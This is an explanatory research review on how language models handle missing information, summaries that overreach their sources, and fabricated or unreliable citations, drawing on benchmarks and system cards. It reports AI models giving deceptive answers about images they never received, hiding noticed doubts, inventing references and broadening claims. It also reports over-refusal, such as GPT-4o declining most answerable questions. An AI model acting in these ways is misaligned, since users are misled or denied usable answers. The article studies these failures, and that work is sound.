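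Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a long system prompt to encourage abstention. It tells the model to respond "I don't know" rather than guess when there is too little evidence for a definite answer. If a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption, the model should question the user and ask for clarification. It should choose from a list of options only if the question is well specified and gives enough information.

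This prompt raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, although the paper shows the gain in charts and doesn't state its size. Llama 3 8B did worse with a prompt that simply permitted it to say "I don't know", which made it decline nearly every question in PopQA. The longer prompt may have worked better because it describes flaws a model can find in the question itself, whereas "when uncertain" requires the model to judge its own memory. This is only a guess, because the models and questions also differed.

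*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models that plan a robot's actions would decline instructions they shouldn't follow, such as contradictory or physically impossible ones. A defensive prompt raised average abstention from about 12% to 82% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from about 19% to 92% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. These rates don't show how many reasonable tasks the prompt made the models decline.

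Kirichenko and colleagues nevertheless doubt that their prompt fixes the underlying problem, which they think is an inability to reason about uncertainty. A prompt can list the situations in which a model should abstain, but the model still has to recognise when it is in one. Their evidence for this problem comes mostly from models trained to reason at length.

### Training to reason, and doubts that never reach the answer

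One might expect reasoning to help, since a model that works through a problem has more chances to notice that something is missing. The researchers tested this with two reasoning models, comparing each with the ordinary model from which its developers had made it:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
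| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, which averages to the 24% fall that the paper reports. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this kind of training targets. Giving s1.1 more room to reason improved its accuracy but left its recall unchanged or worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards definite, confident answers.

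A model's written reasoning often includes doubts that it leaves out of its answer. In one example, s1.1 was asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, but the researchers had deleted the ladder's length from the problem. The model's reasoning mentioned the missing length several times and raised the possibility that the user had forgotten to include it. The model then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options, and answered "6*sqrt(2)" with no warning. Another question consisted only of "How many bolts in total does it take?" The model's reasoning concluded that this must refer to the Golden Gate Bridge, which it "remembered" discussing earlier, and the model answered 1,000,000.

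The judge model found more abstentions when it could read the reasoning as well as the answer, but more of them were on answerable questions. s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself, so its reasoning includes doubts about answerable questions too. A doubt in the reasoning therefore doesn't always mean that information is missing.

The researchers' view of prompts seems a little too pessimistic in light of the ladder example. The model had identified the missing length, as the models given unsolvable mathematics problems often did, but failed to act on it. An instruction that permits "the length is missing" as a final answer could help with that failure.

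These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the model, includes a later run of AbstentionBench. The reasoning version of GPT-5 had a recall of 53%, compared with 44% for its predecessor, o3. Both are below Qwen's 71%, but the figures may not be comparable because OpenAI ran the test itself and describes it as a test of false premises.

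*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, without a supplied document. Each question had two versions, one with the right option and one with a wrong option in its place. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for ChatGPT Astra, at 11.1 points, and Claude Fable 5.1, at 10.8. It was not statistically significant for the other six. Even with the right option present, abstention ranged from 0% for one version of ChatGPT 5.6 to 63% for Astra. Abstention therefore depended much more on the model than on whether the right answer was listed. The test partly measures knowledge, though, because a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing.

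Training can also improve abstention if it rewards a model for declining unanswerable questions and explaining what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model to do this, and the model matched or beat much larger ones at it. The models that were best at general reasoning were not consistently better at abstaining.

### Altering a passage until abstention is right

Much of AbstentionBench involves no document. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested the document case more directly by damaging passages that had originally contained an answer. They took 100 questions that all the leading models in their test could answer from a single Wikipedia passage. Language models then changed the question or the passage by following one of 176 specific instructions, each designed to introduce one flaw. Here is how the six types of flaw would look in the lamp report:

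| Flaw | Question | What the altered report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | What did the lamp cost? | A price for each of two lamps |
| Contradiction | How much longer did the nurses sleep? | 31 minutes in one place, 13 in another |
| Missing information | What side effects did they have? | Nothing on side effects |
| False premise | Why did the trial stop early? | A statement that it ran for six weeks |
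| Wrong level of detail | How much did sleep improve in week two? | Only the average for all six weeks |
| No factual answer | Is the bright lamp more attractive? | Only its size and brightness |

Each flaw came in three strengths. The model should answer at the lowest strength, where the passage looked slightly doubtful but still supported an answer, and abstain at the other two. Four language models made the alterations and then checked them, and the researchers kept only the 1,600 cases that all four approved. A human expert examined 180 of these and accepted 93%.

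The prompt told the model to use only the passage but, unlike Google Cloud's stricter sample prompt, explicitly allowed common-sense inference and basic arithmetic. If the model could not answer, it had to respond with only a code, such as REFUSE_INFO_MISSING_IN_CONTEXT. Each flaw had its own code, and another code covered anything else. The prompt included definitions, examples and an order of priority for cases that fitted more than one code.

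The researchers tested more than 30 model variants and calculated two error rates. The missed refusal rate is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answered, and the false refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that it declined. With a single passage, GPT-4o had a missed refusal rate of only 4.3% but a false refusal rate of 62.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini had a higher missed refusal rate, 21.5%, but a lower false refusal rate, 17.8%. The Claude models had missed refusal rates of about 11% and false refusal rates between 32% and 42%.

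No leading model had low rates of both errors. The false refusal rates would probably be lower for ordinary documents, because every answerable question in this test came with a passage altered to look a little suspicious. But real documents also contain loose wording, and a model as cautious as GPT-4o would often annoy people who had attached a usable report.

Models were much better at recognising some flaws than others. When a single passage lacked the information, they chose the right code 76% to 98% of the time, but when the flaw was the wrong level of detail, even the best model was right only 31% of the time. The first result is encouraging for the question about side effects, at least if the prompt offers a response for missing information. A summary is harder in one respect, because the model has to notice the gap while writing about everything else. Models also used the code for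 missing information as a catch-all, so a user shouldn't rely on the stated reason. If the report gives two conflicting figures and the model responds that the figure is missing, the user won't learn about the conflict.

### Several passages at once

A search step usually returns more than one passage. To cover this case, Muhamed and colleagues altered questions from GaRAGe, an earlier test that asks for long answers based on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. GaRAGe already includes questions that the model should decline because the passages are insufficient, but the researchers started with 100 of its answerable questions. They gave each question ten passages, at most five of them chosen as relevant, and introduced the same six types of flaw.

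Abstaining for the right reason was much harder with ten passages than with one. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with one passage, choosing the right code for 73% of the unanswerable questions, but scored only 36% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 did best with ten, at 47%. These scores count an abstention with the wrong code as a failure, so a failure doesn't always mean that the model answered the question. The missed refusal rate measures how often a model answered an unanswerable question, and it was 53.7% for Amazon's Nova Premier.

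GPT-4o still attempted only 49 of the answerable questions, compared with 357 for Nova Premier. When models answered an answerable question, the relevant passages usually supported the answer, with scores from 83% to 96%. Most failures therefore came from wrong decisions about whether to answer, and a developer who checks only the quality of the answers would miss them.

With one passage, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer changed its score for correct abstentions by less than one percentage point. The type of training mattered more. Versions of the open model OLMo 2 trained on comparisons between better and worse responses abstained correctly more often than versions trained only on examples, in one case 3.4 times as often.

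### Files and images that are not there

Sometimes the document is missing because an upload failed or the user forgot to attach it. In another AbstentionBench example, a user asked OLMo 7B to translate an Italian audio file. There was no file, and the model could not process audio, but it still produced a speech about national security and border protection.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to handle such cases by removing important content from users' requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. It tested the result with questions about scientific charts from a set called CharXiv, with all the images removed. OpenAI classified 9% of the GPT-5 reasoning model's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for o3. In a similar test, in which the web browsing tool had stopped working, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3.

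The improvement did not last. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), GPT-5.2 gave deceptive responses to 88.8% of the questions with missing images when the prompt set strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and to 54% when the rules were more lenient. GPT-5.1's rate was about 34% under both. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the format over abstaining, but this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under the lenient rules.

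RefusalBench avoids this conflict by including codes for abstention in the required format. A developer who wants only a number can do the same by also permitting a value such as "missing". Otherwise, a model asked for the number of nurses with side effects may enter 0 when the document doesn't give it.

More recent models still have this problem. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that had missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, and 500 that needed tools the model did not have. Mythos Preview had a non-hallucination rate of 84.8%, so it invented an input or a tool in about one of every seven prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a related weakness in conversations about health, where GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and did worse when information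 might be missing.

A correct answer about a scan or chart doesn't prove that the upload worked, because the question itself can contain enough clues for a good answer. The Decoder reports on an experiment in which GPT-5.1 was asked about images it had not received. In one version nothing indicated that the image was missing, and in the other the model had to guess. It scored higher when it behaved as if it could see the image. The model's written reasoning may also describe visual details that it never saw.

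## Summaries that go beyond the text

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April to summarise a research paper written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack never looked at memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. They had run poetry workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol, then analysed the poems to learn what the participants thought about environmental change. The summary also got the year wrong.

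Illingworth doesn't say whether the paper was attached. If it wasn't, Claude was working from memory, and the 27% is the same kind of error as an invented birthday. The error is harder to excuse if the paper was attached. Illingworth admits that nothing in the summary itself would have revealed the problem if someone else had written the paper.

In Illingworth's own use, such inventions have since become rare, and the usual fault is now a summary that goes beyond a real source, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

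### Three ways to be unfaithful

A faithful summary makes no claim that the text doesn't back, keeps each claim as narrow and as tentative as it is in the text, and keeps any qualification that would change what a reader concludes. It can leave out nearly everything else. Suppose that the lamp report also states that the nurses chose their own lamps. A summary could then go wrong in three ways:

| Sentence in the summary | Failure |
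|---|---|
| Of 48 night-shift nurses at one hospital, those who chose a bright lamp slept 31 minutes longer on average than those who chose a dim one. | None |
| The bright lamp also improved the nurses' memory by 27%. | Added fact |
| Bright lamps improve sleep. | Claim made broader |
| Of 48 night-shift nurses at one hospital, those with a bright lamp slept 31 minutes longer on average than those with a dim one. | Left-out qualification |

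"Bright lamps improve sleep" is an overgeneralisation, and it also turns a difference between two groups into an effect of the lamp.

The problem with the last sentence in the table is the hardest to catch because the report supports every word of it, so a line-by-line check of the summary against the report will find nothing wrong. But the summary omits that the nurses chose their own lamps, which leaves open whether the lamp made the difference. To find the omission, a checker has to go through the report and look for what is missing from the summary.

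A document-only instruction is meant to prevent added facts. It does much less to prevent the other two failures, since a model can write "Bright lamps improve sleep" using only the report.

### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

The largest test of broadened claims is in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025, *Royal Society Open Science*). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full articles about clinical studies. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles.

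Two experts then coded the conclusions of every text, including the originals, as "restricted" or "generalised". A conclusion counted as generalised if it had at least one of three features. The first is a generic claim, which describes a whole category without any number or quantity, such as "Night-shift nurses sleep longer with a bright lamp". The second is the present tense, as in "the lamp increases sleep", because the past tense ("the lamp increased sleep") limits the claim to the people studied. The third is a recommendation, such as "Hospitals should give night staff bright lamps". A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and mostly agreed with the experts.

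One of the abstracts reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe".

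Scientists also write generalised conclusions, so the researchers measured how much more often these appeared in a model's summaries than in the original abstracts. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. If 65 of a model's 100 summaries have one, the excess is 45 percentage points.

### Asking for accuracy made most models worse

The researchers compared three prompts. The simple prompt just asked for a summary. The step-by-step prompt added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier work on other tasks. The accuracy prompt included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Six models received all three prompts with the medical abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee report these excesses, in percentage points:

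| Model | Simple | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Only 80 of the abstracts had a restricted conclusion that a model could broaden, so including the others makes the models look a little better than they were. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of those 80 with the simple prompt and 61 with the accuracy prompt.

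Across the models, the accuracy prompt roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds less than doubles the chance. If half of the summaries had generalised conclusions before, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise the share to about 66%. The interval is wide enough that the data would also fit a small increase in the odds or a tripling. The step-by-step prompt had no significant effect overall.

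The average is also a poor guide to any one model. The share of DeepSeek's summaries that generalised rose from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%. Asking for accuracy seems to have helped Claude, or at least did it no harm.

Claude generally had the lowest rates, and Claude 2 had no excess across the 200 abstracts. The researchers recommend Claude for summarising science because none of its three versions differed significantly from the originals. That is a generous reading for the newest version they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an excess of 20 points with the simple prompt. ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralised, had an excess of 21.

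Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, had a larger effect than the prompt. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Developers can usually set the temperature, but many chat apps don't let users change it.

Experts had already summarised the same 100 full articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which allowed a comparison with people. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (odds ratio 4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70). These experts were writing for other experts, though, and summaries by a university press office might have generalised more.

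### What the coding rule counts

One objection to the coding rule is that a change of tense is minor. English speakers routinely report findings in the present tense, and "the lamp increases sleep" may be a reasonable thing to write after a good trial. Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that any change of wording that made a claim broader than it was in the abstract counted as an overgeneralisation.

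Tense matters even more to the results than this suggests. Peters and Chin-Yee published a breakdown by type of change for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries with a newly generalised conclusion equals the number that switched from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, both numbers are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo and 10 for Claude 2. Counting only the tense changes, and ignoring the other two features, would therefore have given the same totals.

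The finding still has value. Generic claims are in the present tense by definition, and switches to generic claims were the most common change (51 for GPT-4 Turbo), so the present tense often reflected a broader claim. But the role of tense does weaken one piece of the researchers' advice, to have models report results in the past tense, because doing so would lower the measured rate almost automatically. "The bright lamp improved sleep" would pass even though it leaves out the 48 nurses and the hospital.

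The researchers compared the summaries with the original text. They also did not judge whether the broader claims were wrong, or whether the evidence supported more than the text claimed. In its press release about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Utrecht University omits this distinction and reports that the models produced "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. People also write summaries that are broader than the text.

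The finding about accuracy prompts has narrower support than the finding about summaries in general. It rests on a single prompt wording and on models tested no later than March 2025. The wording doesn't mention scope, and a model that changes "improved blood sugar through 26 weeks" to "is effective" has arguably dropped detail without introducing an inaccuracy. The study therefore can't show what happens when a prompt tells the model to keep the number of participants, the setting and the hedges.

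Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that the backfire resembles what psychologists call ironic rebound, in which people who try not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. Mentioning inaccuracies may similarly make a model more likely to produce them. They stress that nobody has tested this in models. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. They suggest that models generally overstate because the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones. This is plausible and fits what other researchers suspect about abstention, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not test it directly.

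### Instructions that name what to keep

Later experiments with more specific instructions had better results. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied reports that models write from many sources. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if the sources support only a weaker or narrower version of it.

To measure smoothing, they had language models extract a report's main conclusions and search the cited documents twice for each one, first for supporting evidence and then for anything that limits or contradicts it. GPT-5 then scored how much repair each conclusion needed. A score of 1 means no repair, and 2 means adding a caveat. A score of 3 or higher means the conclusion itself has to change, for example in its scope or confidence, and 5 means it has to be replaced.

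All seven systems in the main comparison smoothed. Gemini Deep Research was the worst, with 85% to 93% of its conclusions scoring 3 or more, depending on the set of questions. Some conclusions joined separate findings into a stronger one, an error that can't occur in a summary of a single text. For example, suppose one trial found that bright lamps help nurses sleep and another found the same for earplugs. Concluding that "lamps and earplugs together solve the problem" would be this kind of error, because neither trial tested the combination.

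The researchers then tried to reduce smoothing in two of the models, GPT Luna 5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 61 questions. Their instructions told the model to state the conditions in which a result was shown and not to generalise beyond them. The model also had to report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, avoid conclusive language unless the sources warranted it, and say so if they did not support a conclusion. In half of the runs the model searched the web as usual. In the other half it received the full text of the documents that its earlier report had cited, with an order to use only those. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

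| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents only and the instructions | 12% | 25% |

The third row fairly shows what a document-only instruction achieves by itself. The prompt included the complete sources and allowed nothing else, yet half of Sonnet 5's conclusions still went materially beyond the sources. Telling the model what to preserve halved that share.

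The instructions had less effect on reports based on a web search, and very little on Luna's. One likely reason is that the models read little of what they cited, and a model can't report a limitation from a part of a paper it never received. Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search excerpts, typically of about 585 characters. Sonnet 5 had fetched only 2% of its cited pages in full, although its search results may have contained more text than the researchers could see.

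The percentages are rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Comparisons between rows are more reliable, because the same judge scored them all. The reports written from full documents were 20% to 60% longer than the originals, so keeping the qualifications makes them take somewhat longer to read.

These results are some evidence against ironic rebound. "Do not generalize beyond them" and "do not introduce any inaccuracies" both mention the error, but the first didn't backfire. This may be because an instruction to state the conditions of each result gives the model something specific to look for, while "inaccuracies" does not. The difference may also be due to the models, which are much newer, and this experiment did not test the old wording on them.

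Instructions also affect the causal claims in a chatbot's summaries. In a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Calvin Isch and colleagues looked at social science studies that measure everything at a single point in time and so can rarely show what causes what. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), models' summaries can remove hedges and present findings as causal when the original described only associations.

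Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarised 100 articles with each of four prompts. A prompt that asked for caution cut the share of summaries with unhedged causal claims to an average of 5.0%, and only GPT-4.1 failed to improve. Prompts that asked for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level, or for the study's real-world significance, raised the rate above that of the abstracts in every model. Many people make these requests, probably without realising that they tend to produce stronger claims.

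An earlier part of the same research suggests that the supplied text also affects whether a summary makes causal claims. GPT-4.1 made them in 99.3% of its summaries of the original abstracts. When the researchers rewrote the abstracts to remove the causal wording, the rate fell only to 89.8%. When they kept the wording and added a note that the study could not establish causes, it fell to 41.7%. The lamp report might therefore prevent causal claims better with a line saying that the nurses chose their own lamps, so the trial can't show what caused the difference, than with careful phrasing throughout.

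Illingworth mentions another 2026 study, of six models and 100 articles, in which additions to the prompt also reduced causal overclaims. None of these experiments brought the rate to zero. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), a study of how models explain data from personal sensors, found that telling models to stay within the evidence reduced unsupported interpretations but did not eliminate them. It also warns against relying on hedges to fix the problem, since "may suggest stress" is still an overreach if nothing in the data points to stress.

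### Vectara's leaderboard

Developers who want to compare models on summaries often look at a public ranking run by Vectara. The company also sells the scoring software and a product that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are common.

Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and finance, some of them as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt restricts the model to the passage and adds "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary can't be longer than a fifth of the original, and if the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model has to respond with a fixed sentence. Vectara's detection program then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate leaves out articles that a model declined to summarise,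 and Vectara separately publishes the share that each model did summarise.

When Vectara introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles. Later models have similar scores. CodingFleet's copy of the May 2026 standings lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

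About one summary in ten fails even with a strict document-only instruction. As with FACTS Grounding, every prompt includes the instruction, so the ranking can't show how much it helps. Each summary either passes or fails, so a slightly wrong date can count as much as an invented finding.

The ranking is also a poor measure of whether summaries leave out qualifications. A summary that omits how the nurses got their lamps is still consistent with the report, and the one-fifth length limit forces the model to omit most of the text. A model that copied a few sentences from each article would probably do very well.

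In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's own researchers described limitations in current detection methods and introduced a second judge, FaithJudge, a language model that receives examples of hallucinations marked by people. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. In the results on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), three of the models from the study by Peters and Chin-Yee had almost the same hallucination rate, at 15.9% for GPT-4o, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Yet in that study, with the simple prompt, the excess of generalised conclusions was 45 points for ChatGPT-4o, 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 69 for Llama. A developer who chose between these models by hallucination rate would therefore have had little reason to avoid Llama, which overgeneralised most.

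## Flagging doubtful sources and checking what a citation shows

Checking a summary against its source helps only if the source exists, is reliable and is where the statement came from. Users who add "flag uncertain sources" to a prompt are asking the chatbot to check all three, usually without noticing that these are different checks.

Suppose the lamp summary contains the sentence "Bright light shifts the body clock" and cites a journal article from 2019. The article may not exist, or it may describe a poor experiment. It may also be sound and support the sentence, but the model may have learned about body clocks in training and added the reference to something it would have written anyway. In that case the citation is correct but misleading about where the sentence came from.

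Here is what a model would need in order to answer each question:

| Question | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference exist? | An exact memory of its title, authors and journal | A look in a library catalogue or at the page itself |
| Is the source reliable? | A memory of its reputation, plus signs of weakness in the text | The full text, later studies, corrections and retractions |
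| Did the statement come from it? | A record of what led the model to write the statement | The same record, which a search can't supply |

Without search, a model can check a title only against the same memory that produced it.

### References that do not exist

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 references. They then searched for all 176 references by hand. Thirty-five (20%) did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones had at least one mistake, such as a wrong year or page number. In total, 56% were invented or faulty. The abstract gives the share as "nearly two-thirds", apparently because the researchers, in their discussion, counted the 77 accurate references as faulty instead of the 64 with mistakes.

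Only 6% of the references on major depression did not exist, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, both of which researchers have studied less. This fits the idea that models make things up about subjects their training text seldom covers, although Kalai and colleagues considered references a difficult case for it.

GPT-4o also gave most of the invented references a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that links to a publication. Of 33 such DOIs, 21 led to real articles on other topics, so anyone who checked only that the link opened would have accepted those references.

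Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that a model without search builds a reference from likely parts: authors who work in the field, a plausible title and a well-known journal. References have a rigid format, so the result looks right. In their test of 13 models on computer science topics, 14% to 95% of the references were invalid, depending on the model.

Some of these errors reach print. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security and found invalid references in 1.6% of the papers from 2025, up from an average of 0.9% over the previous five years. They can't show that chatbots caused the rise. Most of the reviewers they surveyed admitted they did not check references thoroughly.

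Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models without search and could not confirm 11% to 57% of their references. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5. The models gave no references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for them, and Naser concludes that asking for references causes the fabrication. That is true in a narrow sense, but leaving out the references doesn't make the remaining text any better supported. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared 36 documents from four chatbots and found that stricter citation requirements went with more invalid references, and looser prompts with more unsupported claims.

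Repetition is a useful check here too. In Naser's data, about 58% of all references were real, compared with 89% of those that a model gave in at least two separate attempts and 96% of those that at least three models gave.

### Asking for real references only

Few researchers have tested whether an instruction to give only real references works. Adıgüzel and Çeler did so in April 2026 with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ten questions about root canal treatment (*Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). One prompt only asked for references. Another required them to be in PubMed, a database of medical literature. The third told the model to act as an expert librarian and give only real, verifiable references with correct DOIs and no fabricated citations. Each model gave five references per question for each prompt, so the two models gave 300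 in all.

Adıgüzel and Çeler scored each reference 0 if it did not exist, 1 if it had an error and 2 if it was fully correct. GPT-5's average rose from 1.22 with the plain prompt to 1.28 with the librarian prompt, and Claude's rose from 1.70 to 1.88, but the differences between prompts were not statistically significant. The choice of model mattered far more, as 79% of Claude's references were fully correct, compared with 25% of GPT-5's.

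Only two of the 300 references did not exist, which is too few to show that the instruction fails to prevent fabrication. Web searches could explain the low number, because the models ran in their ordinary web interfaces, but the paper doesn't report whether they searched. The instruction may have helped with details, since titles were wrong in 17% of references with the librarian prompt and 24% with the plain one. Titles were wrong most often with the PubMed requirement, at 37%.

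Linardon and colleagues deliberately used plain prompts and left verification prompts to future work. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of prompts with and without a request to mark unverified references. A chatbot without search can't look references up, so such a mark could only be a confidence label, with the usual weaknesses of those labels.

A related experiment suggests why the instruction may not achieve much by itself. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, gave four models 144 questions and no search tool, and asked for a paragraph with five references. They then repeated the request with a limit on publication years, typically to the most recent five or so:

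| Model | References confirmed, no limit | References confirmed, with limit | References outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38% | 12% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% | 2.6% |

The models followed the date limit almost perfectly, but far fewer of the references were real. The automatic check left about half of the unconfirmed references undecided, and a manual check of 35 of those found 16 inventions and four real publications, so some unconfirmed references were real. A model can meet a date limit just by writing a year within it, but it can meet a requirement for real references only by citing articles that exist.

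Asking for citations also doesn't reliably improve the sources. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine chatbots on surgical questions. Six gave more references when explicitly asked for citations, but the average quality of the references improved significantly in only one, Perplexity Research.

### References from models that can search

Tools that look references up invent far fewer of them. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, 125 of ChatGPT's 177 references did not exist, compared with 37 of Claude's 138 and 10 of 334 from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, invented none.

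Search doesn't remove the problem entirely. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten models and research agents cited. If a page did not load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, and classed the address as invented if they found none. This method also mislabels real pages that the archive never saved.

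By this test, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses never existed. The highest rate came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which writes long reports from many searches and cited about 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's equivalent cited 41 per question and invented only 3.5% of them. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's mode may be restricted to citing pages it has visited, but they couldn't confirm this from outside.

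They also let three models correct their own citations using a small program that checks whether a web address works. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No wording tested so far has had an effect that large. The model still has to use the results properly, and GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected. The program couldn't determine whether 10% to 20% of addresses worked, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

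A working link proves only that the page exists. Someone still has to read the page to check that it supports the claim, as with the DOIs that led to unrelated articles.

### Whether the source deserves trust

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) treats invented references as a shrinking problem and argues that unreliable sources will remain a problem for longer, since a chatbot can accurately cite a bad page.

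A chatbot's sources can greatly affect how often it hallucinates. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* compared chatbots that answer questions about cancer. They hallucinated in 2% of answers when they drew on a curated cancer information service, 18% when they drew on Google results, and 39% when they had no retrieved text. Models also differ in the quality of the sources they find on the open web. In *WildSEEK* (2026), 77% of the sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved for factual questions were highly credible, compared with 67% for Claude and 63% for Gemini 3.1.

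Many systems don't correct for this before the model sees the text. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that RAG systems usually treat every retrieved document as equally valid, whatever its origin. The model then has to tell good sources from bad, often based on a search excerpt. *SearchAuditor* (2026), an analysis of how search agents fail, lists trust in excerpts, titles and second-hand accounts as a separate type of failure.

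Models don't do this sorting well unprompted. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared answers with and without search, and found that unreliable pages turn up in ordinary results and can change what a model advises. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models four sources, one of which disagreed with the rest. When that source included a plausible description of its method and statistics, the models moved most of the way towards its estimate. They moved almost as far when the statistics were impossible. An equivalent for the lamp trial would be a claim to have estimated the extra sleep to within a second from 48 nurses.

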